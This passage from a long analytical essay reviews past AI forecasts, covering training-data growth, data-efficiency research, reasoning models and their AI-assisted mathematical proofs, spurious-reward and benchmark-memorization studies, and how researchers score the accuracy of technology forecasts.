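Companies then got transfer learning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Build Good AI Solutions When Data Is Scarce* gives the example of a furniture maker that wants to find product defects in more customer reviews than its staff can read. The company once needed a large set of labelled reviews, but it can now show a pretrained model a few examples. This meets the loose criterion for the second statement, that the labelled examples needed for a new task fall from millions to hundreds. The statement deserves only partial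 credit, because by March 2017 engineers were already adapting pretrained image networks to new tasks with fairly small labelled sets, though the change was largely new for text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a better forecast than Gartner because it named the method, identifying transfer learning as the fast-growing approach that would probably work better and spread.

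But the furniture maker needs little data only because a developer used a great deal.

### From a billion words to 33 trillion

The table shows how much text developers used to train some well-known language models. The figures up to Qwen3 come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The last two come from the developers' reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training text (words or tokens) |
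|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 trillion (estimate) |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words. That difference is too small to matter here.

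The amount of training data rose 33,000-fold in about eight years from GPT-1 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 3.7 times a year, which is also Epoch AI's figure for language models in general. Starting from GPT-1 makes the growth look larger, though, because Google had already used 390 billion words for a translation system in 2016, by Epoch AI's count. The increase from that system is only about 85-fold. The strict criterion required total training data to fall a millionfold, but it has risen from either starting point.

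The published figures have not risen since spring 2025. They may not reflect what the leading American laboratories use, since most of that information is secret. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for one of OpenAI's open models from August 2025, but it appears to have inferred this from the computing power used, since it lists 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. Developers may also be running short of good text. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at around 400 trillion tokens and projects that models will use all of it by about 2028. That stock is twelve times what DeepSeek used, and training sets would reach that size after two more years of growth at the old rate.

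### Why more data paid

Using more data is not the same as needing more. The model of 2026 reads far more than GPT-1 did, and it can also do far more. Developers bought text because it was the cheapest way to improve a model, as a formula that DeepMind's researchers fitted in 2022 makes clear. Such formulas are called scaling laws. This one predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token:

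loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stays the same however large N and D get. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third for too little text.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens from its collection. The formula adds 0.06 to its loss for limited size and 0.25 for limited data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so doubling either one roughly doubles the compute. Doubling the weights would have lowered the loss by 0.013, while doubling the tokens would have lowered it by 0.044, more than three times as much.

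DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with slightly less computing power than its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights, was trained on nearly five times as much text, and performed better.

The cost of serving customers also pushed developers to train on more text. The formula favours about 20 tokens per weight, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, developers now use as many as 2,000 tokens per weight. While text was almost free, developers had little reason to test whether AI could learn from less, so their heavy use of it doesn't show that AI needed that much.

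### A child's worth of text

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. That estimate is high, since recordings of young children suggest tens of millions. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour and estimates a total of about 200 million tokens by adulthood.

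DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 165,000 times the human amount. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, but that would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. By the same measure, GPT-1 used only several times as much text as a person, so the gap has grown greatly since 2018.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants can train on their text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like.

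*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results under the 2026 rules with 100 million words. It compares the organisers' baseline, which uses the 2019 GPT-2 design, with new models that learn how to split words into pieces instead of using a fixed list. The table gives percentages for the baseline and the best of the new models.

| Test | Chance | GPT-2 design | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
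| Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Keeping track of things as they change | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Properties of familiar concepts | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Physical common sense | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |

The models learn a good deal of grammar but very little else, whereas a 12-year-old who has heard as many words can also keep track of where an object is after someone moves it. Seven years of newer ideas raised the grammar score only 3.5 points above that of the GPT-2 design, though these are one team's small models, not the contest's winners.

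The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its designers changed which words they hid as training went on. Several other strong entries combined filling in blanks with predicting the next word. Presenting the text from easy to hard, as a child might encounter it, has helped little. The comparison favors the models more than it appears to, because ten passes through 100 million words is a billion words of reading.

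### Getting more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing power. They expect this to become a practical question, because the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the text on the web grows by 3%. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's figure for a human upbringing.

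The researchers first tried the usual remedies of training on the same text repeatedly and enlarging the model. Both helped up to a point, after which the models memorised the training text and became less accurate on new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight towards zero during training and so makes memorising harder. The best value for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Now bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

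loss = 3.43 + 0.05 ÷ N^1.02

with N in billions of weights. That gives 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large model would only get down to 3.43, so almost all of the possible gain had already come.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the floor. Three models of 300 million weights each did better than the formula predicts for a single model of any size, and with retuned settings the floor for very many such models was 3.27. The researchers estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the results of using both larger models and more of them. One small model trained to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit, so the result doesn't have to take much computing to run.

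They also took an existing model and trained it further on mathematical text. Training with their methods on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

The researchers extrapolated the factor of 5.17 from fitted curves to unlimited computing power, and they are also extrapolating when they expect it to hold for larger collections. Even if the factor is correct, closing a 165,000-fold gap would take more than seven such improvements multiplied together. A single one would still be very useful to a laboratory that had run out of text.

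Other researchers have generated extra training data, and the LessWrong essay describes two examples. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simulated grids, each with its own hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and starting with the patterns helped more than starting with ten times as much web text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of related documents to write new ones, which they added to the original collection. On question answering, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much original text. Writing and sorting the documents took extra computing power, as methods that save data usually do.

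### How fast the requirement is falling

The most often quoted efficiency rates are for computing power, not data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. A model can use computing power more efficiently and still need more data. Chinchilla, for example, got better results than Gopher from slightly less computing power, but it was trained on five times as much data.

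The most direct estimate of how quickly AI's data needs are falling covers games and simulated control tasks. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to find how much play each method needed to reach a given score. On Atari games, that amount halved every 10 to 18 months. If that rate had continued from March 2017 until now, the amount would have fallen between 90-fold and 3,300-fold. A millionfold fall would have required a halving about every six months. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent series of measurements for language models.

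Later results on the two-hour Atari test suggest that the progress was real. An early system had needed hundreds of hours of play, but in 2023 *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, reported superhuman performance after two, achieved largely by finding ways to use bigger networks without more play. Systems of this kind start from scratch, so the two-hour figure doesn't leave out any pretraining data.

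The averages hide some very poor results. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, beat the human average over 26 games by a wide margin, but it beat the human score in only 15 of them. In *Private Eye* it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person. It does badly in games where points are rare and a player has to explore with some idea of what to look for.

### Evolution, eyes and ears

People who think the word counts are unfair to AI often argue first that evolution was the child's pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. The largest models take up terabytes, so a genome can't contain anything like the weights of a trained network.

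The genome is too small to pass on large amounts of knowledge, but it could pass on a way of learning. A short description of how the world is put together can replace a great many examples, as the assumptions about pen strokes did in the handwriting experiment. Patel accepts that evolution probably supplied something of the sort. That would explain why people need less data than AI, but the gap would remain, because current AI would still lack the brain's better way of learning.

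Experience during life is a stronger objection in some comparisons. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a spike. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, because they could no longer rely on things they had learned long before they saw the game.

The StarCraft comparison leaves out such earlier experience. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from late 2025, Yarrow Bouchard says that DeepMind's AlphaStar played itself for 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard allows a human professional a generous 23 years of practice, so the person still learns over 2,500 times faster. The LessWrong essay calculates about 13,300 years from AlphaStar's published settings, which would reduce the factor to 580. AlphaStar, which dates from 2019, was trained to copy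 human games before it played itself, but it had no other experience of the world.

Then there is everything a child sees. The LessWrong essay counts one million fibres in each optic nerve, carrying 10 bits a second each, and adds 20% for what the second eye contributes. Over 200 million waking seconds, by the age of 12, this comes to

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At 4 bits a token, 40 trillion tokens hold about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model.

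People born blind are a good test of that argument. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, estimates that over 99% of what the senses send to the brain is visual, yet blind people are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require sight. So most of those bits can't explain why human learning is efficient. Byrnes adds that the largest models also train on pictures, which the figure for text doesn't count.

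But blind people still hear and touch things, which a word count leaves out. Including the senses, Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek's 33 trillion would be a few hundred to a few thousand times that amount. That is probably a fairer range than either 165,000 times as much or a fifteenth, though no one knows how to convert sensory experience into an equivalent amount of text.

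The remaining explanation is that the brain is larger than today's models. It has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while outsiders guess that the largest models have 5 to 10 trillion weights. Larger models need less data, so perhaps AI only needs larger models. Patel replies that, by DeepMind's formula, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

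When a developer divides computing power optimally, the size penalty is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 82%, of the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It therefore needs 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

However, the formula describes one way of training, and Kim and colleagues got a very different curve when they changed the weight decay. We can't use the formula to estimate how little data a brain-sized network would need under a method designed for scarce data.

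### The case that nothing has improved

Patel's best argument compares what it takes to teach one more skill to a model that has finished pretraining and to an adult who has finished school. The adult can pick up a new programming language without a hundred teachers. For the model, a laboratory hires at least hundreds of specialists per skill to write sample answers and marking schemes. Data companies advertise, for example, for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. What humans gain from evolution and eyesight can't explain this difference, because both learners have already had their general education.

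Patel concludes from this that training may not have become much more efficient in recent years, and that developers have mainly supplied wider and better data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) likewise attributes progress chiefly to scale, and reports that the computing power for frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020. Patel also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers and train on them but can't copy its developer's secret methods, so catching up this quickly suggests that most of the progress came from data. This evidence is rather weak, because methods spread too. DeepSeek's report, for example, describes the company's methods in detail.

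The LessWrong essay replies that current models can often learn an invented notation from one example in the prompt, or unfamiliar software from reading the manual once. This suggests that they need a lot of data mainly when training has to change their weights. The essay also argues that AI labs never tried very hard to use less data, and that the known ways to do so would mostly require more computing power.

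Byrnes is not persuaded that the missing pieces are familiar ones. He argues that if any existing general method could learn to drive in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, somebody would have used it, since that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay replies that the resulting network might not fit in a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. But the essay also concedes that a few ideas about learning are still missing, and no one has run the experiment with a computer of unlimited size.

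AI has become more data-efficient, contrary to the claim that there has been no progress. Kim and colleagues report a fivefold saving for text, and the data needed for Atari fell from hundreds of hours to two. Even Bouchard, a sceptic of current AI, grants that data efficiency has been improving, but objects that the improvement is far too slow. That objection is fair for language, where models still use hundreds of times more data than people, even on the generous count of human experience.

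The gap matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Patel points out that a laboratory can afford very wasteful training when it spreads the cost over billions of conversations, and common office tasks supply plenty of examples. Bouchard gives psychotherapy as a harder case, because privacy keeps recordings so scarce that even human students have trouble finding sessions to watch.

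## Testing whether deep reasoning has arrived

AI became much better at problems with many dependent steps in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its working at length before it answers. That was seven and a half years into the decade covered by IBM's forecast. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method with its R1 model in January 2025, and developers now build the leading models this way.

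### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, which does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. That may be too little to multiply 4,718 by 36 in one step. But the model can write that 4,718 × 30 is 141,540 and that 4,718 × 6 is 28,308, then add them to get 169,848. It reads everything it has written so far before it writes the next token, so it can use earlier results in later steps.

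Earlier models could do this when a user asked for the steps, but they often went wrong partway and carried on regardless. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, made them better at it. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, and the model tries each one several times. The program gives a reward *r* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a common method called GRPO, the credit for each attempt is

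credit = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a credit of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems must be moderately difficult for it.

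Nobody has to write out a worked solution, but the checking has to be reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, gives the example of a model that solves a problem correctly but gets no credit because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format.

Accuracy also rises when a model uses more computation to answer, either by writing a longer solution or by trying the problem many times and taking a vote. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the company's previous model solved 12% of the problems on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right one will almost always win.

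What the reinforcement learning adds is less clear. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with this training. They generated solutions with the untrained version, substituting the trained version's token only where the two versions' top-ranked next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting the untrained version's solutions with "Alright", the trained version's usual first word, was enough to recover 35%.

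The small model already had most of what it needed, and training mainly taught it to choose better at a few points. Researchers still disagree about whether such training can also teach new abilities. Results from a model with 4 billion weights are weak evidence about the largest models, which have since solved problems that no person had solved.

### From contests to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned full marks, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

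One of the ESPAI milestones was to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a math contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the top human score was 90. The problems were almost a year old, so the model may have seen solutions in training. Memorization can't explain the olympiad scores, because those problems were new.

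Within a year, language models were also solving research problems in mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) says that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. The problem was the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize.

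Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had attempted. The model solved 63% of the 372 fully and special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the 372 were on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

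The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts were equally expensive, including them raises the cost per success nearly 11-fold, to about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

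The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

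The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved that statement, not an easier one. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of those programs have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

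Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs show that for the permanent, any formula or procedure built from additions and multiplications needs a number of operations that grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions.

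The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, so even 99.99% accuracy on each line would leave 1,700 wrong lines. Nobody could produce such a proof without finding and correcting errors along the way. That ability seemed the best candidate for a definition of "deep", and AI clearly has it in mathematics, with Lean's help.

### "Routinely and autonomously"

The full wording of AI Impacts' theorem milestone requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in today's top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove", so some impressive proofs would not be enough to meet it.

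The October release is good evidence for "routinely". The success rate was 9% on problems that specialists had failed to solve, and a mathematician who solved one in eleven of them would be extraordinary. The release is also the best evidence for "autonomously". Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI obtained most of the results from a single prompt to a single agent. The Riemann proof established a harder theorem but is weaker evidence of autonomy. Torres cites an account in *Quanta* of Alpöge guiding Claude through months of repeated attempts.

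The milestone is probably met, since the survey asked only about feasibility, but the clause "generating the theorems" leaves some doubt because people had posed all these problems. A model can certainly generate theorems, since proving a large one requires stating and proving many smaller ones. But success at answering famous questions doesn't show whether it can pick theorems that a journal editor would find interesting.

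### Mathematics came first

The researchers who answered in 2016 expected one-shot recognition to come decades before any of this.

| Milestone | Years to an even chance | Implied date | Direct answer for the chance within ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object from one picture | 8 | 2024 | 25% | Probably feasible, not demonstrated |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 2051 | 5% | Met by November 2025 |
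| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 2066 | 5% | Probably met in 2026 |

The framing of the question doesn't explain why these forecasts were wrong. People who gave years put the chance of AI reaching the Putnam milestone within 15 years at 10%, and it took less than ten. People who gave probabilities were just as doubtful. Events that forecasters give a 5% chance should sometimes happen, but AI reached both mathematics milestones decades earlier than forecast, and the two misses probably have the same cause.

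One likely cause is that respondents judged difficulty by how hard a task is for people. Almost anyone can recognise a platypus after seeing one picture, and very few people can win the Putnam. But a computer can check mathematical answers millions of times with little computing power, which is what reinforcement learning needs. A program can check whether a model has picked out a half-hidden platypus in a photograph only if someone has labelled the photograph first. Respondents could have known in 2016 that mathematics is easy to check, but they could hardly have known that training on checkable answers would work so well with language models.

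Jim Spohrer of IBM made a similar mistake about order. In a 2017 timeline, he dated commonsense reasoning to 2024 and fluent conversation to 2030, but fluent conversation came first, with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, about eight years early. Whether 2024 was right for commonsense reasoning depends on the definition. If it means knowing that "it" is the suitcase in the sentence about the trophy, the date was too late, because GPT-3 was already resolving nearly nine in ten such sentences in 2020. If it means never making a mistake that a child would avoid, the date was too early, because models still make such mistakes, as the uneven results on easy visual questions showed. The date is right if o1, which appeared in 2024, counts as commonsense reasoning, though its main advance was in mathematics and programming.

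### From recognising to deciding

Mathematics is an unrepresentative test of IBM's forecast, because IBM described deep reasoning as a move from recognition to making decisions, and most decisions have no known correct answer to check against. A manager choosing a supplier, for example, can't run a program to verify that the choice is right.

The loose criterion for the third statement was that a learned system matches qualified people in one field. AI has now met it in mathematics. But if Go counts as a field, AlphaGo, which learned to judge positions and planned many moves ahead, had arguably met it by beating Lee Sedol a year before IBM's report. A forecaster therefore deserves little credit for predicting that AI would meet the loose criterion. AlphaGo could apply its skill only to Go, though, so the breadth of current systems was still to come.

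The strict criterion required learned systems to match people in most professional fields, reliably, with organisations acting on the results. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to testing the first half. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21%.

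That is very fast progress, and it also means that the best agent falls short on most projects. A client who tries the agent first and hires a person when it fails saves money only if

cost of the agent + cost of checking its work < 0.413 × price of the person

For a $500 project, the agent and the inspection together would have to cost less than about $207. That is easy if the client can judge the work at a glance, but if judging it takes an expert half a day, the client may as well hire a person to do the project.

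For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI's staff tested six recent models on tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

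The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. One would expect such failures to judge what is good or important from systems that learned to reason on problems whose answers a program could check. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch AI's standard may be high. Still, Williams raises the same possibility about the Riemann proof. A model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, because this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

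The strict criterion is therefore still unmet with about four months left, and 41.3% is so far from reliable that another model release would not easily close the gap. Even so, AI has clearly moved a long way from recognition towards doing whole pieces of work.

IBM's phrase also left open whether deep learning would be the method. Deep networks do the reasoning, so anyone who expected something else to replace them was wrong. But researchers who still believed in rules were partly right. Lean and many of the programs that mark a model's answers during training apply rules that people wrote, and the networks learned to satisfy those rules.

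### Training on a single problem

IBM hoped that reasoning systems would need very little training, and an experiment in April 2025 seemed to show exactly that. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family on one mathematics problem. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score.

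Another single problem worked about as well. The pressure *P* of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area *A* and the cube of the wind speed *V*, so P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts a pressure of 4 on 2 square feet, which makes *k* equal to 1/256. The model has to find the speed that exerts 32 on 4 square feet:

V³ = 32 × 256 ÷ 4 = 2,048, so V ≈ 12.7

This can't have taught the model much algebra. Before any training, it already answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The official answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong, so training rewarded a less accurate result. Although training used only one problem, the model made 1,024 attempts at each step, or nearly two million by the time it scored highest. By then its working on the sail problem had turned into gibberish in several languages with the right calculation mixed in, though it still solved other problems in readable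 prose.

Wang and colleagues tried changing the rewarded answer. They also tried removing the reward altogether and training the model only to vary its output.

| Training on the sail problem | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for 929,725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a push towards varied output | 63.4% |

About 27 of the 39 points came without any reward. Wang and colleagues traced much of the improvement, whether from one problem or many, to the model learning to put its answers in the required format. On one of Meta's Llama models, the sail problem raised the score only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

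Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, then tested bad rewards on a larger scale. A bigger Qwen model gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when they rewarded correct answers, 24.1 when they rewarded wrong answers, and 21.4 when they gave rewards at random. The same faulty rewards mostly failed on Llama and on OLMo, a family of open models.

Random rewards contain no information about the answer, so any gain from them must come from what the model could already do. Shao and colleagues noticed that this Qwen model often wrote its working as computer code, which it couldn't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with random rewards. They later traced this increase to a quirk in GRPO that strengthens whatever a model already tends to do.

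The switch to code can't be the whole explanation, though. If the accuracy of each style stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would change the overall score from

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4% to 0.90 × 60.9 + 0.10 × 28.0 ≈ 57.6%

which is about 8 points of the 21.4.

Memorization may explain much of the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. MATH-500 had evidently been in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, rewarding correct answers still helped, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

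*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can improve a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects works better still. This is useful to anyone who buys training problems. But the training probably prompts the model to use physics it learned in pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn physics from one mathematics problem.

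This creates a tension between the two moves IBM forecast, because reasoning arrived through big data. Pretraining on trillions of words supplied most of what reasoning models draw on. The later stage of training does need few labels by the standards of 2017. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained their model on about 17,000 problems with answers, whereas DARPA had once put the figure for a deep network at a billion labelled examples. The model made up the difference by generating many attempts of its own to practise on, which takes a great deal of computing power but hardly any new data from people.

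## How accurate comparable forecasts have been

Researchers who checked old technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 89%. The rates vary this much because the researchers counted in different ways, not because some forecasters were six times as skilled as others. Anyone using one of these rates to judge a forecast like IBM's has to know what the researchers counted.

### Which forecasts researchers keep

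*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes the procedure in unusual detail. Mullins, who worked at the consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology, did the study for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose the documents, partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins's team found 769 forecasts in 16 of them, on subjects from population to spacecraft, all made at least ten years ahead. The team rejected eight forecasts because of their wording.

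For 326 of the remaining 761 forecasts, the team ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence of what had happened. They scored the other 435 and judged 152 (35%) right. The true rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 20%, if all the unscored forecasts were wrong, to 63%, if they were all right. It may well be below 35%, because an event that happened tends to leave clearer evidence than one that didn't.

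Dropping vague forecasts also tends to raise the measured success rate. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of forecasts too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 precise forecasts about familiar subjects and gets 30 right, then makes 50 vague ones about unfamiliar subjects, of which a strict reader would count ten as right. A researcher who drops the vague ones reports a success rate of 60%, while the rate for all 100 is 40%. A careful researcher would drop IBM's forecast as too vague, so the published rates describe forecasts that were more precise than IBM's.

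### How close the date has to be

Mullins counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 has a ten-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range, Mullins used that range instead. Under that rule, the 30% margin would not extend IBM's deadline of March 2027.

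For the researchers who in 2016 expected one-shot learning in eight years, the margin is 2.4 years, so the window runs from early 2022 to late 2026. For those who expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 35 years, the window doesn't open until about 2041. Their forecast failed by this rule because AI matched the best entrants before then.

The margin grows with the horizon, from a three-year window for a five-year forecast to an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast. This may be why Mullins found that longer forecasts were no less accurate, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years.

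Researchers also have to decide how to score a near miss. If someone predicted that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005 and they reached 36%, Mullins recorded the forecast as partly realised. Other studies give it half a point or count it as a success.

Even a precise forecast may need interpretation. The same 1964 study that predicted reliable weather forecasts also expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. Mullins's team assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. A stricter judge would give no credit for predicting something that already existed.

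### Scoring probabilities

When forecasters give probabilities, a judge can check their calibration. People are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy in a single number. For each event, it takes the difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average of those squares:

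Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Three of the 2016 milestones, with the chances that respondents gave directly for the next ten years, show how it works:

- Sorting unfamiliar objects: 50%, and it happened, so (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25
- Matching the best Putnam entrants: 5%, and it happened, so (0.05 − 1)² ≈ 0.90
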